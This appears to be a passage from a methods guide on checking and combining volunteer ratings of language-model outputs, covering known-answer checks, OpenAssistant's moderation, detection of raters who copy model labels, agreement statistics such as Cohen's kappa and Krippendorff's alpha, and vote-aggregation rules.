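An organiser who chooses the questions can check raters more directly by including some with known answers. These questions can also determine rewards, and an expert doesn't always need to write them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), paid crowdworkers from the UK and the US labelled quotations by topic. The test questions were four quotations on which people had agreed very strongly in an earlier round.

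Items chosen by agreement tend to be easy, so they are better at catching people who aren't reading than at measuring skill. Four questions are also very few. If each has two choices, a guesser will get all four right 6% of the time, while a volunteer who is 90% accurate will make at least one mistake 34% of the time. Allowing one mistake reduces wrongful failures to 5% but lets 31% of guessers through. It is safer to spread more test items through the work and judge the running total.

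Repeated items can help detect careless raters even when no one knows which answer is better. The software shows the same pair of answers again later, with their positions swapped. Someone who always clicks the answer on the left will choose the other one the second time, and someone who clicks at random will repeat their choice only half the time.

The organiser should repeat comparisons that most people find clear, because even careful people change their minds about close ones, as Zouhar and colleagues' translators did when they scored the same translation twice. Repeating a comparison can't reveal a consistent mistake, since a volunteer who believes a false claim will approve it both times.

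The time a volunteer takes to vote is the easiest thing to check, because the software can record it without asking the volunteer to do anything. In Chiang and colleagues' data, the average answer was 269 tokens, or about 200 English words. Most people need well over a minute to read two such answers, so someone who votes after five seconds has probably read very little.

A volunteer can compare two answers in five seconds if one is blank or in the wrong language. The organiser should decide what counts as too fast based on the length of the text, and look for volunteers who often vote very fast instead of deleting every fast vote. Slow votes aren't necessarily careful either, as the volunteer may have left the page open while doing something else.

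### Moderation by OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant had volunteers check each other's contributions. Kilcher and colleagues list settings that required three reviews for every opening prompt and reply, with an acceptance threshold of 0.6. If this was the share of reviewers who had to approve a message, two out of three were enough. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the three will be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

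The software also deleted any reply that received more than four "red flags". If each person could flag a reply only once, the three assigned reviewers could not remove it by themselves, so other volunteers had to find it and flag it too. A high limit protects writers from a few hostile readers but leaves bad replies in place if few people see them. If an opening prompt received too many flags, the software stopped the whole conversation.

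Volunteers could also report messages to moderators, who were volunteers themselves. Moderators could delete one message or everything a person had written. The software kept deleted messages but left them out of the training data, so a mistaken deletion did not destroy someone's work.

To assess the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector on 3,422 deleted messages and 71,359 retained ones. Deleted messages scored higher on average than retained ones for both sexually explicit content (1.39% against 0.177%) and obscenity (1.965% against 0.574%). The averages for deleted messages were still low, partly because volunteers also rejected messages for other reasons, such as factual errors, and because deleting a message removed every reply below it. The comparison does not estimate how many good messages the moderators deleted by mistake.

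Most of these checks apply to people who write messages. Even the moderators' "Trollboard" counted only complaints about a volunteer's own contributions. Someone who rated hundreds of messages at random but wrote none would give other volunteers nothing to downvote. To find careless raters, moderators would need a separate list based on items with known answers, repeated items and time spent rating.

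Such a list should use rates as well as totals. A volunteer who has made 20 mistakes in 1,000 test items is more reliable than one who has made 10 in 15, but would appear higher on a list sorted by total mistakes.

OpenAssistant's filters for text copied from ChatGPT had the same limitation. They removed messages containing telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but they could also catch honest writers. The project's guidelines told people writing as the assistant to warn, on risky subjects such as medicine, that "as a language model" it could be wrong. A volunteer who followed this instruction and added the word "large" would have triggered the filter. The filters also could not detect a volunteer who asked ChatGPT which of two replies was better and then clicked on that reply, because a click leaves no text to search.

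### Raters who let a model do the rating

Most evidence on people who have a language model do their work concerns paid writing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% said so, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

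Of the 44 researchers, 63.6% had noticed a writing style typical of AI, and the same proportion had noticed unusually fast work. Speed is the more useful sign for ratings because they have no writing style, but it fails if the person waits before clicking.

Volunteers have less to gain from taking shortcuts than crowdworkers, who earn more per hour if they finish sooner. But a project that gives points for every rating can still tempt volunteers to take them. A conscientious volunteer may also consult a chatbot because the subject is difficult. This can help with checking a date, provided the volunteer verifies the chatbot's answer, but it defeats the purpose of asking which poem a person prefers.

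Volunteers who copy their ratings from a language model can look excellent on ordinary checks. Current models will usually pass easy known-answer items, and two volunteers who copy the same model will agree almost perfectly. A project that rewards agreement may therefore rank them above volunteers who judge the outputs themselves.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess raters who may have copied answers from a language model, without knowing the correct answers. The organiser has a language model label some of the same items, then groups the items by the model's label. Within each group, the organiser measures how often two raters agree on the same item and subtracts how often one rater's answer matches the other's answer on a different item. The difference reflects what the two raters noticed that the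 model's label didn't reveal.

Suppose a model has labelled 100 answers "acceptable", but 20 of them are not. Two careful volunteers, each independently right 90% of the time, agree on 82% of the answers. Each calls 74% of them acceptable, so their judgments of two different answers match about 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a score of 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20. A volunteer who copies the model calls every answer acceptable and matches a careful volunteer 74% of the time on both the same answer and different ones, so the score is zero.

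Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on two crowdsourced datasets of subjective labels, using five common language models and simulated cheats. Human labels shared more information with each other than the models' labels did, as long as the organiser and the cheat used the same model. The method was the most robust of those they compared when groups mixed honest raters and cheats.

The results were worse for more complicated cheating. Labels from language models remained somewhat correlated even after the researchers adjusted for the organiser's own model labels. An organiser may need many known answers to detect people who form an opinion and then decide when to use the model's answer instead. The organiser also has to guess which models people are using, and should probably repeat the analysis with several popular ones.

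Neither paper measured how many unpaid raters let a model choose for them. A volunteer project could add an optional "I used AI for this" box to its form, promise not to penalise anyone who ticks it, and analyse those ratings separately. About a fifth of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey had learned of AI use because workers told them without being asked.

### Defences and their cost to honest volunteers

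Vote-rigging can raise a model's position on a public leaderboard, and Zhao and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's defences in 2024 did not fully prevent it. Those defences included bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each IP address and a filter for very common prompts. They were better at stopping automated voting than at telling careful voters from careless ones.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers can also gain an advantage by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best score. Checks on voters can't correct for this selective reporting.

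Each defence against rigged votes also imposes a cost on honest people.

| Defence | How it helps | Cost to honest volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles that test whether a visitor is human | Slow down automated voting | Take time and can exclude people with poor eyesight |
| Daily limit per internet address | Restricts mass voting from one connection | A class sharing a school's connection may run out of votes |
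| Verified accounts | Make it easier to link votes to one person | Deter casual visitors and people who want to stay anonymous |
| Less weight for voters without a good record | Reduces the influence of new accounts | Newcomers count for less, and most may never vote often enough to catch up |
| A written reason for each vote | Gives moderators something to check and encourages thought | Turns one click into a writing task, which a language model can also complete |

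A ten-second puzzle before each of 100,000 votes would take volunteers about 278 hours in total. Showing the puzzle only after a burst of very fast votes would spare most volunteers, and a project could require a written reason only from voters whose records already look odd.

The response to a suspicious record matters as much as the method of finding it. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 56.8% excluded the affected data, 38.6% rejected workers' submissions and 38.6% blocked workers. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that penalising people based on unreliable signs is ethically troubling. Unpaid volunteers don't lose wages, but they may not return after a wrongful ban.

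An organiser can usually begin by having the software set suspicious ratings aside, without deleting them, and calculating the results with and without them. If the ranking hardly changes, there is no need to accuse anyone. If it does change, a moderator can review the records behind the difference, ask the volunteers concerned for an explanation and restore any ratings that prove to be honest.

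## Measuring how far raters agree

Careful, honest raters still disagree, and measuring how much requires at least two people to rate the same item. OpenAssistant collected three reviews of each reply, so its organisers could compare volunteers with one another. On Chatbot Arena, only one user votes on each pair of answers. Anthropic's HH dataset had only one rater per prompt, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Organisers who want to report agreement have to plan for overlap, for instance by sending every tenth item to several people.

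### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same judgment. It is easy to understand, but some of it comes from luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

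Suppose two volunteers each flag 50 of 1,000 answers as false, and 20 of the flagged answers are the same.

| | B flags the answer | B doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags the answer | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A doesn't flag it | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 answers (20 + 920), so raw agreement is 94%. By chance, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the answers and both would pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, for a total chance agreement of 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 = 0.37. The volunteers' agreement beyond chance was a little over a third of the maximum possible.

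### Why rare labels lower kappa

When nearly every answer gets the same label, chance agreement is close to 100%. This leaves little room to improve on chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa sharply. If the two volunteers had each flagged 500 answers and still disagreed on 60, raw agreement would again be 94%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.88.

Kappa can fall in this way even when the raters' skill stays the same. Two people who are each right about 95% of answers, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 90.5% of them however common the fault is. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the answers are faulty, but 0.25 if only 2% are. The lower value is still a useful warning, because when 2% of answers are faulty, 72% of each person's flags are false alarms.

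*PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme case of high agreement with a low kappa. Two annotators checked materials for a test of how language models use people's preferences. On one question, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of situations and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, which made kappa 0. On another question, where the answers were more evenly divided, raw agreement was 99.25% and kappa was 0.985.

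Chance-corrected agreement is undefined when every rater gives every item the same label, because the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), where annotators agreed on 100% of the replies in a sample of interviews because they found none antisocial or impolite.

Neither raw agreement nor kappa is enough alone. In the worked example, the volunteers agreed on 94% of answers, but both flagged only 20 of the 80 answers that at least one of them flagged. A kappa of 0.37 could come from a rare label or from frequent disagreement about a common one. An organiser should publish the table of counts, or at least raw agreement, kappa and how often each person used each label. For a rare tag, it also helps to give the share of one volunteer's flagged answers that the other also flagged, which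 is 40% here.

### Several raters and missing ratings

Fleiss' kappa applies the formula for Cohen's kappa to three or more raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. If three people split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. The average score over all items is p_o, and p_e is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings. Different people may rate different items, but every item needs the same number of ratings.

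Volunteer data rarely meets that condition, since people come and go, skip items and contribute unequal amounts. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of raters and with gaps. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends it for crowdsourced data for these reasons. The formula compares disagreements:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Suppose three volunteers rate whether five answers are on topic, and several of the ratings are missing.

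| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer 2 | No | – | No |
| Answer 3 | – | Yes | No |
| Answer 4 | No | No | No |
| Answer 5 | Yes | – | – |

Answer 5 is excluded because it has only one rating. That leaves ten ratings, four "yes" and six "no". D_o is the average share of rating pairs that disagree within each answer, weighted by the answer's number of ratings. Only answer 3 has any disagreement, and it has two of the ten ratings, which differ, so D_o is 0.2. D_e is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from the ten differ, which is 2 × 4 × 6 / (10 × 9) = 0.533. Alpha is 1 − 0.2 / 0.533 = 0.63.

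Alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing, but it doesn't correct for why they are missing. If volunteers skip the hardest answers, alpha measures agreement on the easier ones. Rare labels affect alpha much as they affect kappa, and in the example with 1,000 answers both are 0.37.

For numerical scores, the usual version of alpha squares the difference between two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 against a 2. Almaghout and colleagues prefer alpha to ordinary correlation because correlation doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If one volunteer gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 but alpha is 0, because the two never gave the same score to the same answer and their scores differ by 2 each time.

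The intraclass correlation is another measure for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Its several versions can give very different results. For the two volunteers above, a version that ignores consistent harshness or leniency gives 1, while one that counts it as disagreement gives 0.33.

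An intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of one rater or of the average of several, so readers need to know which one is reported. If it is r for one rater, it is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) for the average of k raters. A value of 0.40 for one volunteer becomes 0.77 for the average of five, even though the individual ratings are no more reliable.

| Measure | Suitable data |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any data, alongside a chance-corrected measure |
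| Cohen's kappa | Two raters who both labelled every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, with the same number of labels for every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with or without gaps; labels, ranks or scores |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, when the report states which version it used |

For most volunteer projects, alpha is the sensible default.

### Published agreement on model outputs

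People who compare two model answers tend to agree only somewhat more often than they would by chance. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 Prolific crowdworkers, each paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, chose the more helpful answer in each pair. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.25. If votes divide evenly between the two options, chance agreement is 50%, so an alpha of 0.25 means that two people agree about 62.5% of the time.

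In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of preferences between model answers. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements, and found values of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Agreement also varies by subject. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three people, from a pool of 16 whom it calls experts, compare each pair of research reports. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 overall, 0.503 for law and regulation, and 0.348 for the arts. The question raters are asked can make a similar difference. In *SocialPersona* (2026), three annotators agreed more about whether a reply was fluent than about whether it covered a person's interests.

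An overall coefficient can hide large differences between raters. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests automatic evaluators of AI agents, three people judged 150 pairs. Alpha was 0.350, but Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters at a time, ranged from 0.12 to 0.63. All three agreed on 51% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared each crowdworker's score with the average score of the others who had rated the same answer, and found an alpha of 0.320. An average varies less than one person's scores, so alpha would probably have been lower if individuals had been compared with each other.

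Kilcher and colleagues report no coefficient for agreement among OpenAssistant's volunteers. The closest substitute is in *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the eye movements of 24 paid participants, all with at least a master's degree, as they chose between two OpenAssistant replies. The paper describes the replies as model-generated, but people wrote most of OpenAssistant's messages. In 58% of trials, the participants preferred the reply that the volunteers had ranked higher, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Results for the eight groups of participants, each with its own prompts, ranged from 42% to 70%.

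The 58% is a weak result, because the researchers chose the two replies furthest apart in the volunteers' ranking. When a prompt had only two replies, though, these were just the first and second. OpenAssistant's published ranks also combine several volunteers' rankings, so the 58% doesn't measure how often the volunteers agreed with each other. The participants may also have had different tastes from the volunteers.

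| Study | What people judged | Raters, with pay where known | Ratings per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | The more helpful of two answers, 1,000 pairs | Paid crowdworkers | 3 | α = 0.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | The better of two answers, and by how much, about 10,000 pairs | Annotators | 4 | Weighted κ = 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness from 1 to 5, about 12,000 pairs | Annotators | 3 to 5 | Weighted κ = 0.39 |
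| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports in response to Chinese and English queries, 5,651 pairs | People described as experts | 3 | Fleiss' κ = 0.43 |
| *PADMÉ* | Pairs for testing evaluators of AI agents, 150 pairs | Annotators | 3 | α = 0.35 |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Whether answers support users' control over their own choices, 900 answers | 468 paid crowdworkers | About 5 | α = 0.32, each person against the average of the others |
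| *SocialPersona* | Replies in a dialogue, 30 replies | Annotators | 3 | α = 0.79 for fluency, 0.71 for concreteness, 0.65 for coverage |
| Rathi and colleagues | How certain answers sound, five languages | Paid crowdworkers who passed a test | 3 | Fleiss' κ from 0.26 (Mandarin) to 0.45 (English) |
| Almaghout and colleagues | Translation errors, English to German and Chinese to English | Professional annotators | 3 | α well below 0.667 |
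| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | The better of two OpenAssistant replies, 360 pairs | Paid graduates, compared with unpaid volunteers' merged ranking | Up to 3 | 58% raw agreement |

Only the last row includes people known to be unpaid volunteers. The rows differ in task, measure and choice of items, so they can't show which kind of rater is most consistent. But paid raters often do no better than an alpha of 0.3 for general preferences, which suggests that a volunteer project's score at that level isn't proof of careless volunteers.

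The rate at which people agree with each other also doesn't cap how accurately a model can predict their preferences. The study of research reports treats its 71.4% raw agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels. But if 80% of people prefer the same report in every pair, two people agree only 68% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular report matches 80% of individual votes.

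### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the material, the task and the raters, and separates random variation from systematic differences. An organiser needs to know whether raters weren't paying attention, understood the instructions differently or held different views, because each cause needs a different remedy. Often there is more than one cause.

To check for inattention, the organiser can show volunteers some of the same items again a few weeks later, mixed with new ones. Two people who share the same preferences and slip at random equally often will agree with each other as often as each repeats their own choices. If volunteers agree on 60% of pairs and repeat 62% of their own choices, random inconsistency can explain nearly all of the disagreement. If they agree on 60% but repeat 95%, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences in their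 opinions or in how they read the instructions.

Inconsistent raters may have been paying attention but found the choice difficult. De Langis and colleagues tracked people's reading by blurring all the text until they moved the mouse over it. People who disagreed read slightly more slowly than people who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and went back and forth between the two answers more often. Both groups read almost the same share of the words.

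The experiment provides little evidence about people who barely read, because the researchers left out trials in which someone had uncovered less than 10% of the words and recruited only crowdworkers with approval rates of at least 95%.

Asking people how sure they are can help identify hard items without tracking their reading. In *VeriTrail* (2025), freelancers from the hiring site Upwork checked claims against source material. Alpha dropped to 0.38 on claims where at least one freelancer reported being unsure. A volunteer project could send such items to more people before suspecting anyone of clicking at random.

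If the instructions may be causing disagreement, the organiser should rewrite them and measure agreement again on new items. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) shows why the items must be new. Researchers labelled students' messages to ChatGPT by purpose and revised their labels after comparing results. Cohen's kappa reached 0.910 for 8 broad labels and 0.788 for 31 specific ones. On messages held back for testing, kappa was only 0.578 and 0.538 respectively, because the new messages contained ambiguities that the revised labels had not settled.

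Training can make a large difference to agreement, as in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024). When crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated written explanations, alpha was 0.139. In a later round with training examples and a qualifying test, it was 0.721. The test also excluded some people, so better instruction may account for only part of the improvement.

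New instructions can raise agreement without making the ratings better. Volunteers told always to choose the shorter answer, for example, would agree almost perfectly, but their ratings would be useless.

Attentive raters with clear instructions can still hold different views. But even questions of taste can have wrong answers. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of judging whether a photo shows someone in fashionable clothes. Raters can reasonably disagree about what is fashionable, but "yes" is wrong if there is no person in the photo.

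Comparing agreement within groups with agreement between them can show whether views differ by group. If 80% of volunteers in one country prefer formal answers and 80% in another prefer informal ones, two people from the same country agree 68% of the time, but two from different countries agree only 32% of the time. With equal numbers from each country, overall agreement is 50% and kappa is zero, as if everyone had tossed a coin.

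Three ratings per item are too few to see such a pattern in any one item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the Community Alignment dataset, which includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. Its 3,603 raters in the USA, Italy, France, Brazil and India earned between $28 and $90 an hour, and it has subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. A volunteer project that can't get as many ratings could collect ten for each item in a small sample. An organiser who tries many ways of grouping raters will find some differences by chance, so any pattern needs checking on other items.

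Many differences between raters will be personal and won't match any recorded group. In *Diverging Preferences*, raters disagreed substantively on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of the researchers looked for likely causes in 50 of these cases from each dataset, and could assign more than one cause to a case.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
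| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. Their evidence supports this only in part, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers. If a careless rater clicked at random on a pair in which one answer was much longer, the result could still look like a disagreement about length. Having the same people rate these pairs again would have helped to distinguish preferences from mistakes.

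### What counts as good agreement

The most common labels for kappa values come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described these divisions as arbitrary. Their example concerned neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis.

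Krippendorff's limits are stricter. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses them to classify values of 0.80 or more as reliable, values from 0.67 to 0.79 as enough for tentative conclusions, and lower values as unreliable. Krippendorff developed the limits for content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories and draw conclusions from the results.

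Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Krippendorff would reject values below 0.67, but *SocialPersona* calls them "tentative" and calls values from 0.67 to 0.80 "moderate". *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, calls an alpha of 0.38 "fair". *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which examines how papers report their use of human annotators, reports an alpha of 0.585 and raw agreement of 79.2%, and describes the alpha as commonly regarded as "decent".

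A fixed limit also doesn't account for how common each label is. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement between the two raters who were each right 95% of the time was "almost perfect" when half the answers were faulty, but only "fair" when 2% were.

Small samples add uncertainty. If two people make a two-way choice on 30 items and their kappa is 0.70, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.95, a range that spans three of Landis and Koch's five bands. The study of research reports had a much narrower 95% confidence interval, 0.412 to 0.444, because it used 5,651 pairs with three ratings each. An organiser should report an interval with the coefficient, especially when the coefficient is close to a cutoff.

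How much agreement a project needs depends on how it will use the ratings. *Detecting Speech Act Types in Developer Question/Answer Conversations During Bug Repair* (2018) credits this point to the researchers Richard Craggs and Mary McGee Wood. If a project deletes an answer because one volunteer called it false, it needs high agreement on that tag. Much more disagreement is tolerable when a project averages thousands of votes to estimate which of two models people prefer.

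### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Suppose three volunteers check 100 model answers, 30 of which contain a false claim. They all flag the 20 with obvious arithmetic errors and pass the rest, including ten that repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Raw agreement is 100%, and kappa and alpha are both 1.

A fourth volunteer joins who knows that the claim about brains is a myth and marks all 30 false answers correctly. She agrees with each of the others on 90% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.74. If the organiser removed the person with the lowest agreement, the project would lose the only volunteer who was right about every answer.

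Adding a source that agrees with the group raises the coefficient. *PADMÉ* replaced one of the three human raters at a time with a label generated by its own method. Average alpha rose from 0.383 to 0.496 on the pairs that had passed its filters. The paper interprets this as a sign that the generated label gave a more consistent consensus than individual raters did. The increase shows that the label was close to what the raters tended to choose, but it would have been just as large if their shared choices had been wrong.

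## Combining several ratings into one result

When volunteers disagree about an answer, a project that needs a single label must have a rule for combining their ratings. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest rule is a majority vote, which gives each answer the label that most of its raters chose.

### Majority votes and shared error

Suppose each volunteer judges 75% of answers correctly and their mistakes are independent. With three volunteers per answer, all three are right 42% of the time (0.75³) and exactly two are right another 42% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25), so the majority is right 84% of the time. With five volunteers, the majority is right 90% of the time.

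When the majority of three votes decides the result, a third vote can't change it if the first two volunteers agree, so the software can ask for a third only after a disagreement. If each volunteer is 75% accurate, the first two agree on 62.5% of answers, and the average falls from 3 votes per answer to about 2.4.

Jin and colleagues point out in their survey of quality control in crowdsourcing that majority voting treats all responses as independent and equally good. But volunteers often get the same items wrong. For example, they might be right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the answers but only 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those answers repeat a popular myth.

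| Volunteers per answer | Majority right on ordinary answers (80% of the total) | Majority right on misleading answers (20%) | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 30% | 74% |
| 3 | 94% | 22% | 79% |
| 5 | 97% | 16% | 81% |
| 7 | 99% | 13% | 82% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | 2% | 80% |

One volunteer is right 74% of the time, almost the same as before, but three volunteers now reach only 79%. Accuracy peaks at just under 82% with seven volunteers, then falls back towards 80%, because a large crowd judges nearly all the ordinary answers correctly but gets nearly all the misleading ones wrong. More votes remove random error but not the errors that volunteers share. If the mistakes had been independent, 25 volunteers would have been right more than 99% of the time.

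Treating majority labels as the truth when testing a model is therefore risky. If the majority of three volunteers is right 84% of the time, a perfect model will score only 84%, and a model that shares the volunteers' misconceptions can score higher. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns about panels of three or five raters for this reason. It suggests using agreement between raters as a rough guide to the danger, and finds agreement from 0.09 to 0.94 in public datasets. That guide works for random mistakes, but shared mistakes raise agreement and so make the danger look smaller.

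### Averaging scores

For numerical scores, an average takes the place of a majority vote. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). This is the Spearman-Brown formula, given earlier for the intraclass correlation. It also gives the expected correlation between the averages from two separate groups of k raters. If r is 0.3, three raters give 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, and ten give 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. Reaching 0.90 takes 21 raters, so going from 0.81 to 0.90 takes more raters than reaching 0.81 did.

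The formula counts agreement that comes from a shared preference as reliability. Suppose 20% of the variation in single scores comes from the answers' quality, 10% from a preference for long answers common to all the volunteers, and 70% from personal taste and chance. Then r is 0.3. With hundreds of raters, the reliability of the average approaches 1, but if length is unrelated to quality, a third of the variation in the averages still comes from length.

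Harsh and lenient raters, like those who scored the paintings, add noise when they rate different answers. An organiser can subtract each person's own average before combining scores, if each person has rated a fair number of answers and the software assigned those answers at random. Otherwise someone who happened to receive bad answers will look harsh.

Each rater's habits also affect how many people a project needs to compare two systems reliably. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated the best number of raters per item with and without tracking individuals across items. For one measure of error, tracking individuals raised the number from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. On a toxicity dataset, the number rose from 9 to 20 when the calculation allowed for separate groups of raters working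 on separate batches. Most volunteer projects couldn't collect 100 ratings per item, but they can avoid giving each batch to its own small group.

### OpenAssistant's acceptance rule

OpenAssistant's acceptance threshold of 0.6 probably meant that two of a message's three reviewers had to approve it, though Kilcher and colleagues don't explain how the software calculated a message's score.

How many approvals to require depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad message or reject a good one. If each reviewer independently approves 90% of good messages and 30% of bad ones, a two-out-of-three rule accepts 97% of the good messages and 22% of the bad ones. Requiring all three approvals lowers the share of bad messages accepted to 3%, but it also rejects 27% of the good ones, which discourages the volunteers who wrote them.

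### Ranked pairs

To merge volunteers' rankings of replies, OpenAssistant used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. In Kilcher and colleagues' simplified description, it works like this:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many volunteers preferred each one.
2. Sort the winning preferences by the number of volunteers behind them, largest first.
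3. Accept them in that order, but skip any that would complete a circle with those already accepted.
4. Put the reply that no other reply beats at the top, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

The third step matters when the group's preferences are circular, which can happen even if every volunteer is consistent. Suppose three volunteers rank three replies in the order A, B, C, two in the order B, C, A, and two in the order C, A, B.

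| Pair | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 5–2 | Accept |
| B and C | B wins 5–2 | Accept |
| A and C | C wins 4–3 | Skip, because A is already above B and B above C |

The final order is A, B, C. It matches the two clear results but reverses the narrow one, in which four of the seven volunteers preferred C to A. OpenAssistant's reward model trained on every pair of replies with different ranks, so it would learn from this ranking that A is better than C. The merged ranks also leave out the margins, so a 5–2 win looks the same as a unanimous one.

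Ranked pairs handles near-duplicates well. Suppose three volunteers prefer reply A to reply B and two prefer B to A. Someone then submits a slightly worse copy of B, and all five rank it just below the original. A's average position is now 1.8 and B's is 1.6, so averaging positions would put B first. Ranked pairs still puts A first, since A beats both versions of B 3–2.

Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list, a message had at most two replies, so ranked pairs amounted to a majority vote of three volunteers. But the settings changed during the project. When three volunteers rank three replies, their preferences can form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1. The order then depends on how the software breaks ties. If the volunteers ranked at random, this would happen in one case out of 18.

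### Weighting volunteers by estimated accuracy

A majority vote gives a careless volunteer as much influence as a careful one. An organiser who has enough items with known answers can measure each person's accuracy and weight their votes accordingly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating people's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. Dawid and Skene developed it for errors in patients' records.

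*DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for states such as boredom and confusion, used it in four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from everyone's votes.
2. Compare each rater's votes with those labels to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates fall below a set level or the software reaches a set number of rounds.

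Many programs stop instead when another round barely changes the estimates. Suppose Mia, Noah and Omar each judge whether 100 answers contain a false claim. For simplicity, assume that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that each person is equally accurate on both.

| Votes | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 |
| Mia disagrees with the other two | 13 |
| Noah disagrees with the other two | 21 |
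| Omar disagrees with the other two | 21 |

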